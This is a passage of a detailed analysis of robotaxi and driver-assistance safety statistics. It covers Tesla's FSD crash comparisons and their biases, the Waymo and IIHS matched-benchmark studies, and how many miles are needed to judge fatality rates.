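In May 2026 Reuters examined these claims and found that Tesla's figure and the US average counted different crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes when airbags deployed, but its US average included every tow-away crash, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used the same criterion for both. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, did that calculation for Reuters, and the tenfold advantage fell to about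 threefold. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

Benedetti's threefold result applies to the older figures, which mixed FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system intended for highways, where crashes are less frequent. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 but kept the tow-away baseline. The threefold result is therefore not a corrected figure for FSD, and Benedetti said it did not mean that FSD was three times safer, because the method had other flaws.

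As a rough guess, the same correction would raise the current US average from 660,000 miles per major collision to about 2.2 million and cut FSD's advantage over it from 8 times to about 2.4 times. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features would then do no better than the average American vehicle, and the older Teslas would have major collisions more than twice as often as the vehicles they are supposed to represent. These results are surprising enough to suggest another mismatch. Tesla's sensors may, for example, record airbag deployments that never appear in police records.

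Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. In its note, Tesla explains why it chose the tow-away sample over the broader file of police-reported crashes, about 72% of which involve only property damage. Tesla also says it kept filtering to a minimum to preserve the data's integrity. The note gives a good reason to prefer tow-away crashes to fender benders, but it doesn't explain why Tesla included tow-away crashes without airbag deployments.

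Some mismatches work against Tesla. The federal mileage includes trucks and motorcycles, but the crash count includes only crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed. The count therefore misses some truck and motorcycle crashes, which makes the US average look slightly safer than it is. Crashes that nobody reports to the police have the same effect. Both probably matter much less than the airbag mismatch.

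### The age of the cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Koopman told Reuters that Tesla's comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. Most manufacturers have added features such as automatic emergency braking in recent years, so a new car of almost any make should go more miles between collisions than the average car.

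The age gap inflates FSD's multiple against the US average by an unknown amount. Tesla's fleet gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Its manually driven cars with active safety features go 2.6 times as far between major collisions as those without. But the cars without these features are mostly early Model S and Model X cars, whose owners and typical trips may also differ.

Tesla responds by comparing cars within its own fleet, which removes most of the problem, though some of it may remain. In the European dossier, Tesla takes its FSD figures only from cars with Hardware 4. The manual group with active safety features drove 25 billion miles in ten months, about the pace of Tesla's entire US fleet, so it probably includes many cars with older hardware. The difference in hardware would also favour FSD, though less, because every car in the manual group has the main safety features.

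### When drivers switch it on

Drivers choose when to use FSD. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe, and Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is hard for people too. If so, people drive more of the difficult miles manually, which makes FSD look safer in comparisons with both the US average and other Teslas.

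Tesla's dossier contains enough data to measure part of this bias. From January to October 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles in North America and 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Overall, FSD went about 2.5 times as far between major collisions as these manually driven cars did. Weighting the manual rates to FSD's mix of roads reduces that ratio to about 2.0.

The size of the remaining bias is unknown. Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that it cannot yet separate its fleet data by traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It tells regulators to read the results as "observational associations", not as causal estimates, but on its American website it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

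Tesla's partial answer is a set of tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with results recorded by weather and time of day. The tests measured whether FSD could handle a junction or a crosswalk without the safety driver stepping in. They are useful evidence that FSD can cope with rain or darkness, but they cannot show how many collisions drivers avoid by switching it off.

The people who use FSD may also differ from those who don't. Koopman divided Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles by roughly 2.9 million equipped US vehicles and got only about 2,200 miles per vehicle, which suggests that many owners rarely or never use FSD. He suspects that those who pay for it are more mature drivers in wealthier areas with better roads. That would also make FSD look safer, but Tesla has published no data that would test his suspicion.

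### Five seconds

If a driver takes over from FSD and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash in the manual group. Tesla says the five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. Its Safety Score, a rating of how customers drive, uses the same interval and excludes both driving with FSD and the five seconds after it disengages, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

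Koopman objects that people can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. NHTSA's 30-second window would include more crashes involving these slow responses, but also some that the driver alone caused after a routine takeover. NHTSA chose that window for reporting crashes, so it isn't necessarily right for calculating Tesla's crash rate either.

The short window favours FSD, but only Tesla has the data to measure by how much. In the early 2026 figures, about 1,050 major collisions would have to move from the manual group to FSD for the two rates to be equal, which is more than the 830 that Tesla attributed to FSD. The window probably makes the 2.4 ratio somewhat too high, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

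### The supervising driver

Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training told Reuters that they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Collisions that drivers prevent this way don't appear in FSD's count. That doesn't bias a comparison of people driving with and without FSD, but it could be a large source of bias in the claim that the software drives better than people, as Tesla's executives have suggested. Nobody outside the company can measure the size of that bias.

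In its dossier, Tesla accepts the narrower reading. It credits the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and calls it a "fundamental mischaracterization" to judge FSD only by how well it executes manoeuvres.

The fixed-route tests give some idea of how much the driver contributes. Tesla's safety drivers completed 611 runs, totaling about 23,000 km, on routes that the company had designed to be difficult. The runs included more than 230,000 tests, and FSD passed about 99% of them. It failed a test when the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or within the law. A 1% failure rate would mean about 2,300 failures, or one every 10 km, although a single intervention could fail several tests. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in these tests, but the safety drivers were there to prevent them.

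Estimating how many of those interventions prevented a collision requires counterfactual simulation of the kind Waymo uses. Tesla's robotaxi record, which Fortune put at 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, is not a substitute because it counts a broader range of events.

### Crashes that leave no data

According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damaged transmitters and poor cellular coverage can keep crash data from reaching the company. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

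These losses make FSD look safer relative to the US average, because the police record a fatal crash whether or not the car transmits anything. They matter less in the comparison between Teslas, where the ratio of 2.4 would change only if Tesla lost a larger share of major collisions from one group than from the other. Tesla has published no estimate of the share lost from either group.

The effect on the total is probably small, since most cars with a deployed airbag can presumably still send a message. It could be serious for the deadliest crashes, but Tesla publishes no fatality rate for FSD. According to Koopman, Tesla's reason is that the car's automatic records don't show whether anyone died. He finds this unconvincing because Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway.

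### What European regulators saw

In late 2024, Tesla applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for the approval it needed to offer FSD in Europe. A letter that November linked to Tesla's safety report and claimed that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). RDW approved the system on April 10, 2026. Soon afterwards, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators a presentation that included the sevenfold comparison with the average American driver and an estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers told Reuters that the estimate assumes Teslas with FSD would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

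The regulators reacted differently. A Swedish official said his agency looks "beyond headline figures". A Norwegian official told Tesla enthusiasts that the company had produced its figures itself and that they were hard to reconcile with official accident statistics. In Greece, a regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" to support approval, but the transport ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

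RDW says it did not rely on marketing claims. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes comparing recent Teslas without FSD with test vehicles that had driven in Europe with it. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs. The Dutch transport minister, quoted in Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, also said that the decision was not based on Tesla's statistics. Alvarez (2026), in *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"*, adds that the American figures are for a different version of the system from the one Europe approved.

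European test driving alone could not have established a collision rate. Tesla reports that its European test fleet drove about 1 million miles without a collision due to FSD's performance. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would average about one collision, major or minor, over that distance, and would have none roughly a third of the time. RDW's conclusion must therefore rest on something else, such as its own test runs or counts of emergency braking. It may also rest partly on American collisions. According to the dossier, RDW and Tesla spent several months auditing the collision data, and the FSD collisions in that data come from North America. RDW has not said how much weight it gave them.

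RDW has declined to publish its evidence, citing its duty to protect manufacturers' information. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April and "at least as safe" in June. Norway's road authority, which saw data from RDW's assessment, said that the figures on Tesla's website were different and showed FSD as safer. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, describes messages in which Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector travelling to witness the tests. RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. Outsiders therefore cannot check how independent the testing was, although none of this shows that the approval was wrong.

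Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports that European customers had 12 collisions in 102 million km with FSD from April to August 2026, and 627 in 1,296 million km of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. The collision rate with FSD was therefore 4.1 times lower, down from 5.2 times in July. Because there were only 12 collisions with FSD, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.4 to 8. Highways made up 64% of the FSD distance and 45% of the manual distance. Weighting for that difference lowers the multiple to about 3.4, but it does not correct for drivers choosing when to switch the system on.

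Eight EU countries allowed FSD by October 2026. France had refused in July because of speeding and weak driver monitoring, neither of which a collision ratio measures. EU-wide approval requires the votes of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, could take place on December 15, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group.

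## The view that matched crash rates permit comparison: Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Tesla's headline figure compares supervised software in fairly new cars with every vehicle in the United States. Waymo and IIHS hold that a driverless fleet can be fairly compared with human drivers if the same kind of crash is counted for both, and if both drove in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary widely by location. Using rider-only miles also avoids the problem of the supervising driver in Tesla's figures.

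### How Waymo matches the two sides

Waymo publishes its comparison on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub, which it updates as NHTSA releases new crash reports. The method has six steps:

1. Waymo adds up its rider-only miles. By the end of June 2026 it had 271.3 million in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.
2. It takes its crashes from the reports it files under the Standing General Order. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.
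3. It sorts the crashes by outcome: any reported injury, a serious or fatal injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and an airbag deployment in the Waymo car. Injuries count whether the person was inside or outside the Waymo car, and regardless of fault.
4. It calculates a human benchmark from state crash and mileage records for the same counties, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
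5. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
6. It reweights the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive.

Both rates must also use the same unit. A fleet's rate is based on its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to be based on vehicles too. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that compared its fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look almost 80% worse than they are.

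The correction in step five raises the human crash rate by 47%, based on the federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

For step six, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile. In outline, the calculation is:

reweighted benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crashes per mile in the cell)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi company does three quarters of its driving downtown, the human average reweighted to match is 5. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles is then 60% below the human benchmark, instead of 33% below the original average.

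Waymo introduced reweighting in October 2024. Release notes from Waymo (2025) show that the change raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag deployments, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injuries. Each increase made Waymo look better by comparison, but an increase is plausible because people mostly hail rides in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often per mile.

### Waymo's results

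*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. When the hub opened in September 2024 with 22 million miles, Autonomous Vehicle International reported reductions of 84% for airbag crashes, 73% for injury crashes and 48% for police-reported crashes. Reweighting alone would have raised the 73% to about 79%, so part of the rise in Waymo's injury figure since then comes from a change of method.

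The main peer-reviewed results come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Waymo's rates of crashes with injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments were significantly lower than the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were down 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with airbag deployments were down 91% (76% to 98%). None of the paper's 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

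The hub's latest figures run to June 2026. The last column is calculated from the published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | about 13 |
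| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 |

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a serious injury only once a police report confirms it, and marks cases without a report as unknown. A single late report could raise the count by a third, but that would lower the reduction only to 93%.

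Front-to-rear collisions accounted for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half the total, and the reduction for this type was 48%. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404.

In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between the injury crashes the benchmark predicts and those Waymo had, assuming at least one injured person per crash. It is much more sensitive to the benchmark than the percentage reduction is. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction would be 74%. Without reweighting as well, it would be about 66% if the 29% adjustment from 2024 still applies, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 360. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the benchmark with or without these adjustments, but the 841 figure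 is reliable only if both adjustments are accurate.

The airbag result is sturdier. It includes no correction for unreported crashes, and without reweighting the reduction would still be about 78%.

### The Insurance Institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, used the same federal reports but handled them differently. It began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because General Motors and Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and Waymo and the contractor that employed its test drivers both reported some of Waymo's. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

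The researchers then excluded 239 of these, or 24.5%. The automation was not engaged in 107, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Some incidents were excluded for more than one reason. Two more had narratives too incomplete to judge, which left 736 incidents.

The hardest step was deciding which of the 736 crashes were comparable to those in police records. The researchers read the companies' narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They avoided using repair costs or towing as a cutoff, because even a light bump can lead to a large repair bill or a tow. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. A complaint of pain usually was not enough if the person left the scene. Two of the three authors had to agree on a case,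 and all three discussed those without such agreement.

They judged 577 crashes, or 78%, too minor for a police report. Another 80 were reportable and 79 were "maybe". They counted the maybes as reportable, which works against the automated cars. The effect of these judgements on Waymo's driverless cars, which drove 49.96 million miles, is easy to calculate from the paper's tables:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
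|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares every scrape on one side with police-reported crashes on the other, so it can't show who drives better. It does show that the study's result depends on reading narratives.

That reading would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. For the true count to be that high, the researchers must have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor. The federal reports often note whether police were involved, which allows a rough check. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes judged too minor, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the reportable ones.

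These percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted, although they take the percentages as a sign that their count is conservative. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and the reduction falls from 68% to 59%. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so the actual reduction is probably larger than 59%.

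Another weakness is that the operators write the narratives. Jang found that this can influence a language model reading them. In 26 crashes, federal data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's reading of the narratives matched in only seven. People may be harder to mislead, but IIHS's researchers had similar texts, nearly all partly redacted. The two studies do agree on rear-end crashes. Using the contact data instead of the narratives, Jang found that automated cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them. IIHS counted two crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle and 13 in which another vehicle struck it, a ratio of 0.15.

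### Results by city and crash type

The 68% combines very different results from four cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Pooling the cities hardly affects the total. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's rate is 67% below that weighted average.

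The 35% figure for San Francisco has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 58%, and the human crash rate there looks too low. Human drivers had about half as many police-reported crashes per mile as in Phoenix but nearly the same rate of injury crashes (1.27 and 1.33 per million miles), so most of the gap is in crashes that only damaged property. Waymo notes that California's police data systematically miss such crashes, and Arizona required reports for damage above $300, while California's threshold was $1,000. Counting only injury crashes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, though Waymo's rate is based on only five crashes.

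The results by type of crash are given below as R, Waymo's rate divided by the human rate. Some rows overlap.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | R (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car rear-ends another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle rear-ends the Waymo car | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
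| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Any nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The reduction is largest for crashes that a driver can prevent alone, such as running into the car ahead. It is smaller, and not statistically significant, for crashes in which the vehicle is hit from behind.

The cyclist row seems to contradict Waymo's hub, which reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. But IIHS had only three cyclist crashes and included ones without injuries. Companies must also report very minor contacts with cyclists that would rarely reach the police if a human had been driving. The hub is the better evidence on injuries to cyclists because it has nine injury crashes where 65 were expected.

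### Why one study finds 68% and the other 82%

The IIHS figure covers police-reportable crashes of any severity up to 2024, and Waymo's covers injury crashes up to mid-2026. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The rates behind those two percentages differ widely. IIHS gives 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.51 for humans (including fatal crashes), while the hub gives 0.67 and 3.77. Both of the hub's rates are about two and a half times as high as those from IIHS. For its own cars, Waymo counts any alleged injury, including those in crashes that IIHS would consider too minor to report. For human drivers, it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense neighbourhoods. IIHS does neither. Each study counts Waymo and human crashes on a roughly comparable basis, so the ratios are similar even though the rates differ.

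Taking one rate from each study gives very different answers:

| | IIHS's human rate (1.51) | Waymo's human benchmark (3.77) |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS's rate for Waymo (0.28) | 81% lower | 93% lower |
| The hub's rate for Waymo (0.67) | 56% lower | 82% lower |

All four rates are labeled injury crashes per million miles, but only rates from the same study are matched. A reader could make Waymo look much better or much worse by choosing which rates to compare across studies.

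Waymo and IIHS also disagree about San Francisco, even though their totals agree. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times IIHS's human rate of 1.28. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the areas covered. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars didn't drive, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts its cars served.

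Waymo's definition of "the same place" matches the driving more closely, while IIHS's is simpler and leaves less room for adjustment. With IIHS's human rate and only the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% below the human rate, not the 90% shown on the hub. Two careful studies can therefore find benefits of different sizes in one city because they define "the same place" differently.

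### Mileage that only Waymo can supply

IIHS counted the crashes and built the benchmark itself, but it took Waymo's mileage from the company's 56.7-million-mile paper. Both studies therefore rely on the same mileage data. If Waymo overstated its mileage, both would make its cars look safer than they are.

A modest error in Waymo's mileage would not change the result much. If the true mileage were 10% lower, the reduction IIHS found would be 65% instead of 68%. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if the company had overstated its mileage more than threefold. That would be hard to hide in a commercial service whose trips and fleet size outsiders can roughly estimate, but the federal crash reports contain no mileage to check Waymo's figure against.

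The bigger problem with voluntary disclosure is that the method works for only one company. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles separated. They also call their method unsustainable because people cannot keep reading every narrative as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

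Human mileage is uncertain too. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of police-reported crashes in Phoenix hardly changed, but the federal estimate of miles driven fell by 18%, which raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55. In San Francisco, the estimate rose by 29% and the crash rate fell. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. They kept the estimates, which they found had little effect on the overall conclusions. The effect is larger for a single city and year. Waymo's 2024 crash rate in San Francisco was 31% below the human rate for that year but 48% below the human rate for 2023.

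### What outsiders can check

Waymo's main reply to doubts about its figures is that anyone can recalculate them. It publishes its mileage by city, the federal report number and outcome of each crash, and the number of human-driver crashes, human-driven miles and Waymo miles in each cell. Outsiders can check the crash list against NHTSA's files, undo the reweighting or use a different benchmark. Tesla publishes nothing comparable for FSD.

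People have used the files. After Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse contacted Waymo in 2024, the company began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added several injury crashes to its total. At the same time, it reclassified a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the riderless bike slid into a Waymo car. The bike's contact with the car injured nobody, but police databases would count an injury anywhere in the sequence, so Waymo decided to count it too. Both changes made the company's figures slightly worse.

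Waymo still chooses which results to display. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from the hub, citing gaps in California's data. These crashes had shown the smallest reduction of any outcome when the hub opened. Waymo's reason is sound, and the figures remained in the downloadable files, but a casual visitor now sees only the more favourable outcomes.

### Empty cars and average drivers

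A driverless car can crash with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. In IIHS's sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Having fewer people to injure benefits the public if the car would have made the trip anyway, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo has a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

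The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as older vehicles. That is the right comparison group for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average local driving, but the comparison doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that found only slightly smaller reductions in claims when its cars were compared with recent models, which suggests that vehicle age explains little of the difference.

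Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers. Its rates range from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles, so they evidently include many crashes too minor for IIHS's count. The data covered only about a million driverless miles by Waymo. Waymo says no public source now gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

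### Where the results apply

Matching also limits what the results cover. Neither comparison includes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The match is incomplete even on ordinary streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS could not adjust for this because no data on mileage by speed limit exist for either group. Time of day, by contrast, probably biases the comparison against Waymo. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, a benchmark that ignores time of day sets the expected crash rate too low for them.

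Waymo's cars have also driven more than four fifths of their rider-only miles since the IIHS study ended, so its result describes an earlier period. The hub covers the newer miles but combines results from every software version since 2020. It has no results yet for Dallas or Houston, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in August 2026. It also gives no separate figure for fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

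## The view that no crash rate is enough

Even a well-matched crash rate may not show how often a system kills, whether its next software update will be as safe, or how often it drives dangerously without crashing. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that the independent researchers he interviewed were unconvinced that self-driving cars crash less than people do. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles*, says a safe car must achieve a lower rate of harm, which he calls "table stakes", and also meet several other conditions.

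### How many miles a fatality rate needs

Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before their absence means much. The standard calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, its cars must drive so far without a death that a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

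e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. (The same formula applies to rare failures in language models, with attempts in place of miles.)

Each death raises the requirement. With one death, 2.996 becomes 4.74, the average at which a fleet would have one death or none only 5% of the time. Dividing these numbers by the human rate gives the miles needed:

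| Deaths so far | Average to rule out | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Showing that a fleet is safer by a modest margin takes far more driving. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show it. One that is 5% safer would need 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

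A larger improvement could be detected in fewer miles. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would be possible at about 2 billion miles. According to Zipper, human drivers now average about one death per 80 million miles, or about 25 over that distance. A fleet with 16 or fewer deaths would be significantly safer.

Some estimates of how long this will take are already out of date. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average driver. He assumed about 13 million miles a year at the shortest trip length he considered. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it now drives more in a month than he assumed for a year. At that pace it would reach 2 billion miles around the start of 2035.

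The rarity argument is much weaker for injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries. Waymo has driven 271.3 million, and its reported reduction in injury crashes is 82%.

### The fatal crashes so far

Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. He says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told him that dividing miles by deaths gives Waymo a worse record than the average American driver, at one death per 64 million miles rather than one per 80 million.

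Two events are too few to support that ranking, and Raifman agrees that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear conclusion. A Poisson interval gives the range of true averages that could plausibly have produced an observed count. For a count of two, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Over 127 million miles, that is 0.19 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, compared with a human rate of 1.25. Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about a seventh of the human rate to more than four times it.

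The two figures are also not directly comparable because Waymo's counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, while the national figure counts deaths. A human benchmark that counted every vehicle in a fatal crash (the one in San Francisco involved seven) would be higher than 1.25 and would make Waymo look better.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its five reported areas. That count should include the two fatal crashes, so at most one more crash could have been fatal, unless a police report is missing. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would give an interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which still includes the human rate.

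In August 2026 a Waymo car was involved in another fatal crash in Dallas, which is outside those five areas. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of the empty robotaxi. A count of Waymo's fatal crashes includes this one only if it covers crashes in which the Waymo car was not at fault.

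Counting only fatal crashes caused by Waymo's cars does not settle the question in Waymo's favour. If they caused none in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on their rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, just below the human rate of 1.25. But the human rate includes deaths in crashes that a given driver did not cause. If drivers at fault accounted for 60% of it (an invented share), the matching human rate would be 0.75, and Waymo would need about 400 million miles without causing a death to bring its upper limit down to that rate.

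Koopman thinks a crash should be judged by whether the car could have avoided it, not by who was to blame. A skilled defensive driver, for example, might avoid a crash when someone else runs a red light. This test is more useful for improving the software, but it requires a judgement about each crash, and outsiders rarely have the sensor data.

Sceptics have a more specific argument based on the known deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but its cars have been involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If their death rate were also 95% below the national rate, about 0.17 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of two or more would be about 1%. A higher local benchmark would raise that chance, but the two crashes are still some evidence that fatal crashes have fallen less than serious-injury crashes.

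Counts of zero can also mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Atlanta and Los Angeles. Over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles the expected number is about 10, and the chance that such a fleet would have none is less than 1 in 10,000.

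Critics make the same mistake. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans puts Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter, a single incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If that means one crash out of three, the ratio would fall to 1.0 without it, and the 95% interval around 1.5 with all three included would run from about 0.3 to 4.4.

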